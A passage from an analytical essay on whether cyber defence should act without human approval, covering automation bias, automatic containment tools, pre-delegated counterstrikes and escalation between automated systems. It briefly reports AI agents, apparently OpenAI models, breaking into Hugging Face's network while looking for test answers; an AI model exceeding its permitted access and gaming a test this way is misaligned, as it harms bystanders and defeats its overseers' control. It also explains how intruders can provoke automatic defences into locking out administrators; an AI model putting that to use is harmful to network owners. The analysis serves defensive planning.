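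In one respect, both experiments probably overstate how well a real approver would do, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. On the grid, the engineer sees "isolate these forty computers" first and then decides whether to agree. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

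The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. If the engineer can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse, the operator should expect too many approvals.

More accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The engineer may therefore be least alert when a usually accurate system makes a mistake. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports conflicting results in earlier research and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

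None of these experiments tested a tired engineer on a real network at three in the morning. They give a planner good reason to measure the approver's error rate, but the planner can't take that rate from their results.

### When approval becomes empty

Approval is empty when the person giving it has almost no effect on what happens. Often the cause is too little time to check each request. If a proper check takes five minutes, an engineer can make at most 96 checks in an eight-hour shift. If 400 requests arrive during that shift, the engineer has an average of 72 seconds for each. If the engineer has sixty seconds to veto action on a list of forty computers, that leaves an average of 1.5 seconds per computer.

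Frequent false alarms can also make people stop using a warning system, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. If the engineer ignores the requests, a real attack keeps spreading under a human-in-the-loop rule, and every false alarm takes healthy computers offline under a veto window.

Managers can also make human approval meaningless by instructing staff to trust the software more than it deserves. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was likely incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Giving reviewers more time does little good if the rules already require them to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats human oversight as a problem of organisation more than of screen design.

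An operator can check its own records for empty approval. An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign, but its meaning depends on how often the software is wrong. If the engineer approved 99.5% of proposed disconnections and later investigation shows that 10% of the proposals were mistaken, the engineer caught at most one mistake in twenty. If only 0.5% were mistaken, the same approval rate could come from perfect checking.

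Decision times help to show whether people review the evidence before approving a response. If opening the evidence takes thirty seconds and most approvals take four seconds, most are given without reading it. Some quick approvals are reasonable, since some attacks are obvious. It is more worrying if difficult cases take no longer than easy ones.

The most direct test is to plant false alarms. The operator inserts realistic but mistaken requests among the real ones, disables the commands behind them and counts how many the engineer approves. The test needs many planted alarms. An engineer who catches all of 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of such alarms, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the engineer has to catch 59 in a row.

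The operator should also replay some past attacks, because an engineer who refuses every response would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false alarms. It should spread the tests over months so that the engineer doesn't learn from them to distrust the system.

The grid operator could also show the engineer the raw readings and ask for a quick verdict before displaying the software's recommendation. This would allow the operator to measure automation bias as *Stuck on Suggestions* describes, by counting the cases in which a person starts with the right judgement and then gives it up for the machine's wrong one. Asking first would probably also reduce the bias, but it would take a few seconds.

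Adding a written explanation to each request is a less reliable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The engineer may learn more from a list of the erased files than from a fluent paragraph justifying the software's conclusion.

If the tests show that human approval adds no real check, the response is in effect automatic, with a delay. The operator can reduce the number of requests or give the engineer more time to review each one. If neither works, the operator should treat the response as automatic and limit it accordingly.

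### Preparing people to decide faster

Many delays come from poor preparation, so an operator can often shorten them without removing human approval. Colonial's supervisor could act without first making a series of phone calls because the company had decided years earlier who had the authority to do so.

In *Using Wargaming to Model Cyber Defense Decision-Making*, Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen describe something similar they observed in Finland's team at Locked Shields 2023, a NATO exercise in which teams defend networks against live attacks. The team consisted mainly of reservists and had prepared for longer than average. Each squad leader was responsible for one part of the network and could act there without asking, as long as the squad used the shared tools and procedures. Leaders also met for hourly briefings, and a small group tried to predict the next attack so the team could prepare.

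The researchers credit this preparation and delegation with making decisions efficient. Finland performed well, but the researchers watched only one team and did not compare it with a less prepared one, so it is hard to say how much time these habits saved. They also distinguish carrying out a plan from handling unplanned events, which requires a deep understanding of cybersecurity. Rehearsal probably helps less with unplanned events, and a preset automatic rule is also least likely to suit them.

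Faster machines can also give people more time. Horowitz argues that if software detects a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to consider whether the warning is real. Similarly, on the grid, software that collects the evidence, checks the maintenance calendar and wakes the engineer within ten seconds shortens the delay while leaving the decision to the engineer.

Preparation can shorten a response only so far, however. Colonial's well-rehearsed staff took about seventy minutes to close the pipeline after finding the ransom note, while NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes. Even if Colonial's supervisor had decided instantly, the fifteen minutes needed to carry out the order would have been too long against an attack that fast. Good preparation may cut approval from an hour to five minutes, which is fast enough for many intrusions by people and AI agents, but it can't get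 approval down to the 8.5 seconds in which Slammer's infections doubled.

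## Automatic containment inside one's own network

Human approval takes minutes at best, so software has to contain the fastest attacks on its own. Many companies already let software act without approval, mostly to filter internet traffic and disconnect office computers. Most of the published results come from the firms that sell the software.

### From a warning to a disconnected computer

Automatic containment software combines signals into a confidence score that an attack is under way. On the grid operator's network, a program deleting files on one computer could be the work of a clerk tidying a folder. If the same program deletes files on six computers, under the login of an administrator who is on holiday, an innocent explanation is much less likely. Once the score passes a threshold, the software chooses an action from a list, such as disconnecting a computer or disabling an account,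 and carries it out. It also logs the evidence and the action so that an engineer can check the decision and reverse it.

Microsoft published the timings of one such case in August 2026. A user at QNET, a direct-selling company, had opened a malicious file, which used an ordinary Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detectors in Microsoft's Defender software raised alerts at 09:23:20. Over the next 102 seconds, Defender compared the alerts, found malicious code running on one computer and no sign that the attacker had moved to others, and chose to isolate that computer. The isolation was complete 128 seconds after the first alerts.

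About four-fifths of that time was spent working out what was happening, and the disconnection took twelve seconds. A sixty-second veto window would have raised the total to just over three minutes. Even without the veto window, 128 seconds is too slow for the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures, though easily quick enough for the average one. Microsoft also measures from the first alert. The user had opened the file at some point between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may already have had most of an hour on that computer.

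Defender blocks an isolated computer's traffic except to Microsoft's security services, so staff can inspect and release the computer remotely. The isolation also expires automatically, which limits the damage if a computer is isolated by mistake and nobody notices. However, an attacker whose code is still on the computer may wait for the isolation to expire.

### Filtering floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands or millions of computers send a target more traffic than it can handle. An automatic filter looks for something the unwanted packets have in common, such as their size or destination port, and drops the packets that match. Staff can reverse this at once by removing the filter.

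Cloudflare, which sells this protection, reports that its systems filtered 18.2 million floods aimed at networks in the third quarter of 2026 without human intervention. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes, up from 89% in its report for the same quarter of 2025. The 2025 report also describes the largest flood recorded until then, at 29.7 terabits per second, which lasted 69 seconds (The Hacker News, 2025). If the filter had waited sixty seconds for a possible human veto, it would have started with nine seconds of the attack left.

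Some floods may have been short because the filtering worked and the attackers gave up. A few last long enough for people to take over the response. In the third quarter of 2026, the longest flood from devices infected with Mirai, a family of malware that hijacks internet-connected gadgets, ran for almost fifty hours.

Cloudflare's 2026 report omits how long its filters took to start working and how much legitimate traffic they dropped. The 18.2 million figure is hard to judge without the second number, because a filter that dropped all traffic would also stop every flood.

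The grid operator's web page for reporting power cuts suits automatic filtering well, because a filtering mistake would turn some customers away for only a few minutes. A filter on the line that carries substation readings needs more care, because the control room may act on those readings.

### Isolating computers and accounts

Disconnecting one computer does little good if the attacker has a stolen password that works on all the others. Defender can therefore contain an account too, so that an attacker can't use it to move around the network. According to Microsoft, this protected a medical research laboratory in August 2023 from an attack whose first signs appeared at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. A newer feature, called predictive shielding, tries to work out which accounts the attacker could use next and restricts them before that happens.

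These actions are now routine. Defender disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month, according to a Microsoft figure reported by Cyber Security News.

Wrong actions are harder to count. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a computer only when its verdict reaches a threshold "maintained at 99% precision", meaning that 99% of positive verdicts concern a real attack. If that held for all 35,000 incidents, about 350 a month would be mistakes. The real number could be quite different, because the 99% describes the detectors' output, as trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out. It doesn't measure how often the whole system cuts off healthy computers at customers' sites.

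An operator can get a better figure for its own network by copying part of Microsoft's testing. Before releasing a new detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, where it cannot act. The grid operator could similarly log what its own rules would have disconnected over a month and have an engineer investigate each case. The month might not include a real attack, so the operator would also have to replay past attacks to find out what the rules miss.

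### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Software can contain the clear cases and leave the unclear ones to a person if it can distinguish between them. Two research systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for educational networks that uses fixed rules to respond to alerts. Many people on these networks may share one internet address, so blocking it can cut off bystanders along with the attacker. The rules sort alerts by type and frequency. If the risk is high, the system can block the address immediately. Medium-risk cases wait for an administrator, and low-risk ones go on a watchlist, where repeated activity moves them to a higher risk level.

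The system keeps a list of protected addresses and checks it twice, the second time just before blocking an address. Blocks can have a time limit. If the system crashes partway through an action, it checks the firewall after restarting. If it can't determine whether the block was applied, it leaves the case for a person instead of retrying.

A small language model writes advice for the administrator, but it can't change the risk level or the firewall. Processing an alert took 33 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting for the model. The model could handle only one alert at a time, so when eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, the batch took about five minutes. At that rate, a grid engineer with forty infected computers would wait roughly 26 minutes for the last piece of advice.

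It wasn't clear that the model's advice was worth the wait. Huynh and colleagues ran ten invented cases three times each. The output met all their criteria in 30 of 30 runs when it used stored guidance and no model, compared with 18 of 30 when the model wrote it. Guidance already existed for these familiar kinds of alert, and the researchers think a model may help more with unfamiliar ones.

Huynh and colleagues tested the program on a single computer with 30 simulated alerts, and it routed all of them as its rules required. They did not measure how often those rules would block the wrong person.

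*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to ask a person based on how well it can justify its next action. The system learns from past records which events cause which others. It uses this to build a map of permitted steps, which requires it to gather certain evidence before it can disconnect anything. Two AI agents then assess each step. One earns rewards mainly for stopping attacks, and the other for opposing disruption that the evidence doesn't support.

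The system then scores its own explanation from 0 to 1:

score = *w*₁ × clarity + *w*₂ × completeness + *w*₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1. Clarity is high when the conclusion rests on a few stable signals, completeness when the system has encountered many similar situations, and confidence when its estimates are steady and the two agents agree. The system may act alone if the score is high, and it gathers more evidence if the score is middling. It refers the case to a person if the score is low or the agents strongly disagree.

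On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the system caught 96.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. The share of harmless cases flagged rose to 21.2% when Zhang and colleagues removed the sceptical agent, and to 59.4% without the map of causes.

Those improvements are large, but they were measured on recorded laboratory traffic, where nobody lost a connection because of a mistake. The published error rates also imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. On a working network almost all traffic is harmless, so flagging 1.8% of it could still produce a great many false alarms.

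The score has a weakness too, because an average can hide a low part. Suppose the weights are equal and the grid operator's system meets a situation unlike almost anything it has seen, with 0.9 for clarity, 0.3 for completeness and 0.9 for confidence. The total is 0.7, which may be enough to go ahead despite the low completeness. An operator could set a minimum for each part as well as for the total, but this would not help if both agents had the same blind spot, a risk Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

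### The 2023 roadmap and what exists now

In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a roadmap that CSET and the Alan Turing Institute published in June 2023, Lohn, Knack and colleagues found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally and expected deployment to take years. Two months later, Defender was containing accounts at the medical research laboratory.

Both accounts can be right, because Lohn and colleagues were writing about agents that learn by trial and error, choose among many different actions across a whole network, and help the network recover afterwards. Defender only picks from a short list of actions that people have designed and tested, so it would hardly meet the roadmap's definition.

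The learning agents of 2023 were primitive. In a leading competition, they defended a simulated network of thirteen computers. They had 158 possible actions, but the winning entry chose from only 36. Agents trained on one network performed poorly if it changed slightly, and nobody was sure how to have an agent defend an additional computer without retraining the agent.

Language models have since eased that problem. In the Unit 42 and Hugging Face intrusions, AI agents found their way around networks they hadn't been trained on, and there is no obvious reason defending agents couldn't do the same. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes defensive agents that plan, remember earlier events and can start containment in near real time. It also rates fully autonomous agents as a very high security risk and hard to audit. US Army Cyber Command still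 kept a human in the loop for its agents in October 2026.

Narrow automatic containment is now ordinary, but the broad defender described in the roadmap still seems rare outside laboratories. One obstacle that Lohn and colleagues described is setting the agent's goal, which has little to do with how clever the agent is. An agent whose goal is to keep malware off every computer can succeed by switching every computer off. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise needless disruption.

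### When containment harms its owner

Correct containment can cause trouble if staff don't recognise it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which a user typed a password into a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts saw accounts and devices failing across the organisation and thought an attacker was spreading through it. They called in security leadership before anyone worked out that Defender was responsible.

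On the grid operator's network, an engineer who misread containment in this way might shut down healthy equipment to stop an attack that was already over. A plain message on the engineer's screen, naming the tool and the action it has just taken, would prevent much of this.

An attacker can also trigger an automatic defence deliberately. Enriquez (2026) tested this on a small network with 18 user accounts for *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Enriquez imitated an intruder using several of the accounts until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could get into the system that manages them.

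An attacker would need enough access to create suspicious activity under several accounts, and a larger or better configured network might fare better. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep automatic disruption on and exclude selected users or devices where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, said such features need careful tuning because attackers can use unconfigured ones to lock out administrators and delay the response.

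Excluding every administrator would exempt the accounts that most need containing, since a stolen administrator's login carried NotPetya through Maersk. The grid operator could instead keep one emergency account that the software can't disable and nobody uses for daily work, with its password in a safe. It could also cap the number of accounts that the software may disable in an hour before a person has to agree. A cap of ten would have left eight of Enriquez's accounts working. In a real outbreak, it would also leave any stolen accounts beyond the tenth working, so the engineer would have to answer quickly when the software reached the limit.

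### Changes that go everywhere at once

In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Welchia then sent out so many test messages to find more computers to repair that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's internal network, and disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks.

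Welchia's author had no right to change those computers and didn't know what each one was doing when it restarted. A grid operator has the right to patch its own machines, but its tools can do similar harm. If an automatic rule patches three thousand computers the moment it detects an attack, they may all download the patch over the same line and restart together, possibly including the computer the shift engineer is using to follow the attack.

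The outage of 19 July 2024 began with security software that the affected organizations had chosen to install. CrowdStrike sent a routine update of its detection rules to Windows computers around the world. One rule relied on a twenty-first piece of input when the software supplied only twenty, and the mismatch made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

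Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to fix them one at a time, often by hand. Defender's isolation is easier to undo because it preserves the connection that staff need to reverse it. In Enriquez's test, however, the software disabled the account that an administrator would have used to restore the rest.

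In a staged release, a small group of computers gets a change first, and the rest get it only if that group keeps working. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program this way, but not its detection rules, which it wanted to deliver quickly. If the faulty rule had gone first to 1% of those 8.5 million computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for its rules.

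Staging takes time, and an hour's trial would be useless against an attack as fast as NotPetya. But the faulty CrowdStrike rule crashed computers almost immediately, so a trial of a few minutes would probably have exposed it. The grid operator could try an emergency rule for two minutes on one computer of each type it owns. It can test its ordinary containment rules for weeks, because it writes them long before an attack.

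### Disconnecting part of an industrial network

A power company normally has an office network, for things like email and billing, and a separate control network that runs the equipment. The simplest way to contain an attack at an industrial site like this is to cut the link between the two networks. If the data-erasing software is still only on the office network, this keeps it away from the equipment, and the power stays on.

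However, the company may need the link more than it realises. Colonial Pipeline couldn't restart until it had repaired its business systems, so an automatic rule might have stopped the pipeline a few minutes sooner but would not have let it restart any earlier.

Cutting the connection between the control room and the equipment, further inside the network, is much more dangerous. Disconnecting a laptop means one person loses email, but a disconnected turbine keeps turning while the control room can no longer monitor or adjust it. Local controllers can hold their last settings, and protective devices can stop the turbine if it overheats. But if the attacker's software has already reached the controllers, disconnecting them leaves it in place and shuts the operators out.

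Suddenly shutting down a power station also carries risks that switching off a laptop does not. Supply on the grid has to match demand from second to second, so other stations have to replace the lost output almost at once, or the grid operator has to cut some customers off. An engineer can reconnect a laptop in a minute, whereas a large steam-driven station can take hours to return to full power. Zhang and colleagues warn that in power grids a false alarm can cause as much disruption as a real attack.

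Measured results from such places are scarce. Microsoft's automatic isolation of whole devices covers workstations, and the two research systems worked on simulated alerts and recorded traffic. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) describes a gentler form of isolation that Microsoft offers for critical assets. It restricts some of their functions so that essential services can continue. On the link to its control network, the grid operator could similarly use an automatic rule that blocks commands from the offices but lets readings flow out, so that planners and engineers could still see the state of the grid.

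The operator can measure the effect of a full cut in advance by disconnecting the offices from the control network on a mild Sunday, when demand is low, with engineers standing by at the substations. If the first problem appears after six hours, staff would have about six hours after an automatic disconnection on a similar day to find out whether the alarm was real, and probably less in midwinter.

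## Automatic counterstrikes against the attacker

Containment leaves the attacker's rented servers running. Even if the grid operator disconnects every infected machine it knows about, those servers will still send instructions to any it has missed and to other victims. A government could adopt a rule that its software disables the servers as soon as the erasing starts, without human approval. The rule would resemble one that isolates laptops, except that the servers belong to someone else, in a country that has no part in the crisis.

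### The case for striking back at once

Defenders may be able to stop some attacks only at their source. Suppose the rented servers control erasing software in two hundred organisations, including hospitals and water companies, and most of them have no automatic containment. Disabling two servers might protect them all, but the hosting company's night desk isn't answering and the host country's government wants a formal request. Feaver and Geers allow for such a case in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), a comparison of nuclear and cyber command. They would rather ask the foreign country's police and system administrators for help, but accept that it may not come, or may come only after irreparable harm.

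Leaders may also be out of reach, because an attack that opens a war might take down the telephone network first. Even a president who can be reached may need an hour to understand what the servers do. Feaver and Geers expect politicians always to lag behind specialists on this subject, and think instructions written beforehand may be the best way for leaders to get the outcome they want. A rule that lawyers and engineers have debated for six months could well be more restrained than an order from a frightened cabinet during an attack.

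The last argument is deterrence. According to NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), a country retaliates only if it is confident enough about who attacked it, so a rival that expects the country to be unsure will be more aggressive. If a machine always struck back, the rival could no longer hope that the victim would hesitate. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (January 2026) treated credible deterrence as especially urgent because AI is speeding up cyber operations.

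A counterstrike needs to be automatic only if it must stop an attack within minutes. If the president is unreachable, a general with standing orders can act. When the United States planned for a president who might be dead or cut off, it gave the authority to people rather than machines. A government can also guarantee retaliation without making it immediate.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances if there was clearly no time for the president or a stand-in to decide. Feaver and Geers call this kind of pre-authorisation "pre-delegation". Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked the Pentagon to brief the commanders so that they would all understand "the letter and the spirit" in the same way.

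Leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without permission, and these two goals conflicted. They also wanted tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Pre-authorising commanders to launch made the first goal easier to meet and the other two harder. Pre-authorisation had to work even if all communication with Washington was lost, so a commander with this authority also needed everything required to give a valid launch order. That commander could then make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below.

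A program that can strike back without approval must hold the tools and passwords to do so, and an intruder who takes over the program gets them too. A bug could also trigger a strike. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed computers belonging to the company's customers, but a similar fault in a counterstrike program would damage the computers of people who had never chosen to use it.

The generals also posed risks. Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Software won't have LeMay's temperament, but it also can't understand the intent behind an instruction, and Eisenhower cared about both.

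Feaver and Geers find a much stronger case for pre-authorising defensive weapons than offensive ones. A nuclear-tipped air defence missile was useful only for the short time that enemy bombers were in range, and it would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. An offensive weapon would have exploded on enemy soil, putting far more pressure on the enemy to escalate. Even the defensive weapons put allies at risk, which troubled Eisenhower enough that he handled the matter personally.

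The authority spread from defence to offence. Declassified papers describe a plan for "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, so a Soviet attack could apparently have led to a nuclear strike on China too. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders retaliate against only one of the two countries, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers think that authority over cyber weapons is even more likely to spread this way, because the weapons are less destructive and leaders will worry less about delegating their use.

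### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Feaver and Geers write that nuclear and cyber attacks can both arrive fast and by surprise, and that both involve technology few decision-makers understand. They add that malicious code crosses a network far faster than a missile crosses an ocean, but that a whole cyber operation usually moves at human speed, through many steps that defenders can interrupt. Slammer is an example of the fast code, while the spies who stay for months are running the slower kind of operation.

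They conclude that some automation of defence is inevitable, because even a commander with advance permission may respond too slowly. An aggressive counterattack, however, takes so much skilled human work that they think advance permission might save little time. They cite Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who observed that a president can have a factory bombed at any time, but a sophisticated cyberattack takes months or years to prepare.

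AI agents may have shortened that preparation considerably since 2017. But to disable the rented servers within seconds, the military would already need access to them, and the attacker may have rented them only a week earlier. An instant counterstrike is most practical against computers that the military has been watching for a long time. Officials have then also had a long time to discuss those computers and perhaps to warn the hosting company.

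The comparison fails because cyberattacks are harder to attribute. Ballistic missiles, as Feaver and Geers put it, "have a return address", while most cyber investigations end at a hacked and abandoned computer. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on US Central Command's networks, including classified ones. It suspected a foreign intelligence agency but never established which, so a rule for automatic retaliation would have had no reliable target. The Pentagon could still defend itself. Because the code had arrived on a flash drive, it banned flash drives throughout its networks worldwide.

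Feaver and Geers also argue that cyberattacks do too little damage to justify the risks that leaders accepted for nuclear war. This argument is weaker than the one about attribution, because lower stakes also make a mistaken counterstrike less harmful. The deciding factor is that a victim can usually stop a cyberattack by defensive means, such as having an internet provider discard traffic from the attacking server. Nobody could be confident of blocking a salvo of missiles.

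Feaver and Geers would allow counterstrikes in stages. Defenders should first discard the attacker's traffic. If that fails during a very serious attack, the military might stop only the malicious program on the attacking computer, then shut down the whole computer, and in extreme cases physically destroy it. They would permit blocking without knowing who the attacker is, but would require firm attribution for significant retaliation. Because the computer may also serve a hospital or another country's power supply, they expect human commanders to weigh the possible harm before acting.

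### MonsterMind

In an August 2014 interview with *Wired* magazine, Edward Snowden alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, was developing a program called MonsterMind. Snowden was a former contractor who had leaked NSA documents. According to the interview passage quoted in Techdirt's *Snowden*, the program would watch internet traffic for patterns that matched known or suspected attacks and automatically block those attacks from entering the country. The article added that such programs had existed for decades, but that MonsterMind would have a new ability to "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

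The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that the NSA declined to comment on the specifics. The claim about striking back rests on Snowden's account, and he described a program still "in the works". His account is poor evidence that any state has run an automatic counterstrike system, though his objections apply to any such system.

He worried that an attacker in China could make an attack look Russian, so that the United States would end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Disguising the source of an attack this way is called spoofing, and there are two main ways to do it. Attackers who flood a target with traffic need no replies, so they can put a false return address on each packet of data. Attackers who do need replies can break into someone else's computer and work from there. The return address is then correct, but a counterstrike would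 hit another victim's computer.

The same trick can cause a mistaken block, but that does less harm than a mistaken counterstrike. If the grid operator's provider blocks the hospital's address by mistake, the hospital can't reach the grid operator's website until someone lifts the block. If a program wipes the hospital's server, staff may lose the records they need that night.

*Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine* (2014), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, also separates the program's automatic blocking from its automatic counterstrikes. It finds automatic blocking useful and unproblematic, but argues that once software has blocked an attack, there is no good reason to strike back without human oversight. It also argues that an automatic counterstrike would break international law. The argument about oversight seems right whenever blocking works, but it doesn't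 settle the hard case of the two hundred organisations, where the attacker's software is already inside their networks and many of them can't block anything in time.

Snowden was concerned about the automatic blocking. He said the NSA would have to intercept all private communications entering the country, without warrants, to recognise attacks at the border. This problem does not arise when a grid operator filters its own traffic.

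The Christian Science Monitor also reported Snowden's claim that the NSA had tried to hack into a major Syrian internet router in 2012, disabled it by mistake and temporarily cut off internet access there. If that is true, skilled people with time to prepare misjudged how their hack would affect a single machine. A program that picks its target in seconds, based on the address an attack appears to come from, would have less information about the computer it was targeting.

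### Wrong targets and the value of a threat

Outsiders who know what triggers an automatic counterstrike can direct it at a target of their choice. A criminal group that wants a hospital's servers destroyed could attack the grid from those servers to provoke a counterstrike against them. A simulated attack in 2010, in which malware took down the mobile phone system and the power grid, led officials to suggest a national "kill switch" for the internet. Martin Libicki, a cyberwar researcher at the RAND Corporation, raised a similar concern, warning that hackers could hijack the switch and asking why anyone would do their job for them, as Mercuri reported for Fordham University. Enriquez's test of Microsoft Defender showed the same problem on a small scale, since the intruder could get every account disabled just by looking suspicious.

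Striking the wrong target also weakens deterrence. A threat deters a rival because attacking raises its chance of being punished. Suppose an automatic system would strike the rival 80% of the time if the rival attacked, and 50% of the time if it did nothing, because others keep framing it. Attacking would then raise the rival's risk by only 30 percentage points. A slower system that struck a guilty rival 60% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time would raise that risk by 55 points, so it would deter the rival more even though it responded to fewer of the rival's attacks.

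A threat deters only people who know about it, so a secret counterstrike program deters nobody. Feaver and Geers describe the same difficulty with nuclear authority, where publishing some of the plan helps deterrence but publishing too much helps an enemy defeat it. Publishing the trigger for a cyber counterstrike would also show third parties how to set one off.

A government may not need to advertise an automatic counterstrike system to deter attacks. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, observes that if other countries know the United States can carry out impressive cyber operations, the threat of reprisal is already part of its deterrence. That threat works without immediate retaliation. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, for example, President Obama promised a response at a time and place of America's choosing.

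Some intrusions have no hostile state behind them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI models looking for answers to a test. An automatic counterstrike by Hugging Face or the US government would have hit either another American company or a bystander whose computers the models were working through. It could not have deterred the intrusion, because apparently nobody had decided to attack Hugging Face. Calling OpenAI would have been a better response, but Hugging Face didn't yet know that the agents were OpenAI's.

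Such an accident could do much more damage in a military crisis. If an AI model being tested accidentally entered the grid operator's network and started changing things, the government's software would detect a capable intruder moving fast through a vital system during a stand-off with a rival. A planner would probably write those conditions into a counterstrike rule.

### Libicki's case against haste

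Libicki made the general case against rushing in *Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace* (RAND, 2012) and summarised it in testimony to Congress in March 2013 (RAND, 2013). Computers may work in nanoseconds, he said, but a response is really aimed at the people who command the attackers, and people take as long to persuade in a cyber conflict as in any other. Knocking out a computer achieves little when a substitute can be close at hand.

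Libicki also rejected the idea that the side that strikes first wins. A government gains much less by striking first in cyberspace than in a nuclear war, where it might destroy the other side's missiles. It can't disarm a country's hackers, who need only laptops and a connection. Retaliation at best prevents the next attack, and Libicki thought that attack might be smaller anyway, because victims learn from the first one, for instance that they shouldn't have connected their industrial controls to the internet.

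A government that commits itself to respond, however, may end up doing so before the facts are clear. Libicki thought there was a real chance that any given attack came from a miscalculation, a spying operation that went wrong or someone acting without orders. He also warned that talking loudly about how much cyberattacks hurt tempts others to launch them, perhaps to provoke the victim into a foolish reaction. In a passage that Slabodkin quotes, the 2012 book attributes crises less to unavoidable features of cyberspace than to each side's exaggerated fear of "what may result from its failure to respond".

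States have often delayed retaliation. Feaver and Geers note that Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged its nuclear programme. Nobody seems to have concluded from the delay that Iran would never respond.

All this is persuasive about punishment. It applies less well to an attack still in progress, where the aim is to save the computers that still work and nobody needs persuading. Whether a counterstrike could save them depends on how the attack operates:

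| Attack in progress | What disabling a remote server would do | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A worm that spreads by itself, such as Slammer | Nothing, because the copies need no instructions | Containment on each network |
| A flood of traffic from thousands of computers | Little, unless they all take orders from a few servers | Filtering |
| Erasing software that waits for orders from rented servers | Stop new orders, until the attacker rents another server | Blocking traffic to the servers |
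| An intruder copying out secret files | Interrupt the copying, and perhaps destroy files already taken if no other copy exists | Cutting the victim's connection |

NotPetya's seven minutes at Maersk don't support counterstrikes, though they are the best argument for speed. By the time anyone could have hit a server, the copies inside Maersk were spreading on their own. Libicki's remark about substitute computers also applies to the third row. If the attacker has a spare server ready, disabling the first one may gain the defenders only a few minutes. The attacker may also have written the software to start erasing data if it loses contact. Blocking the traffic could trigger the erasure too, so defenders would want to examine a captured copy before they block traffic or disable a server.

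Counterstrikes make sense against only a narrow set of attacks. The attacker's software must depend on a few servers that can't be quickly replaced, many victims must be unable to contain it or block its traffic, and the hosting company must be unwilling to help or too slow. The military must also have a working way into the servers and a fair idea of who else uses them. Confirming all of this takes longer than getting approval for the strike.

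### When two automatic systems respond to each other

Suppose the rival also has an automatic counterstrike system, and the grid operator's government disables the rented servers. The rival's program classifies this as an attack and disables a government server. The government's program then retaliates, and the exchange can continue without anyone approving it.

Let *q* be the probability that any one response sets off another. The government's first response happens for certain. A second happens with probability *q*, a third with probability *q* × *q*, and so on, so the expected number of responses is

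1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

The expected number of responses is 2 if *q* is 0.5 and 10 if *q* is 0.9. If each program takes ten seconds to respond, ten responses take 100 seconds, which is about as long as it takes to wake a minister. Some chains are much longer than average. When *q* is 0.9, about 12% run to more than twenty responses.

The formula assumes that *q* stays constant, but *q* might fall as each side runs out of targets it can reach or if someone disconnects a system. It might also rise if each round of damage makes the programs more sensitive or leads officials to loosen their limits. The formula also assumes that each response sets off at most one other, but a counterstrike that passes through a third country with its own automatic system could set off two. If each response has a 60% chance of provoking each of two systems, it provokes 1.2 further responses on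 average. In this simple model, more than half of all chains never end, although real ones would stop once no working systems were left.

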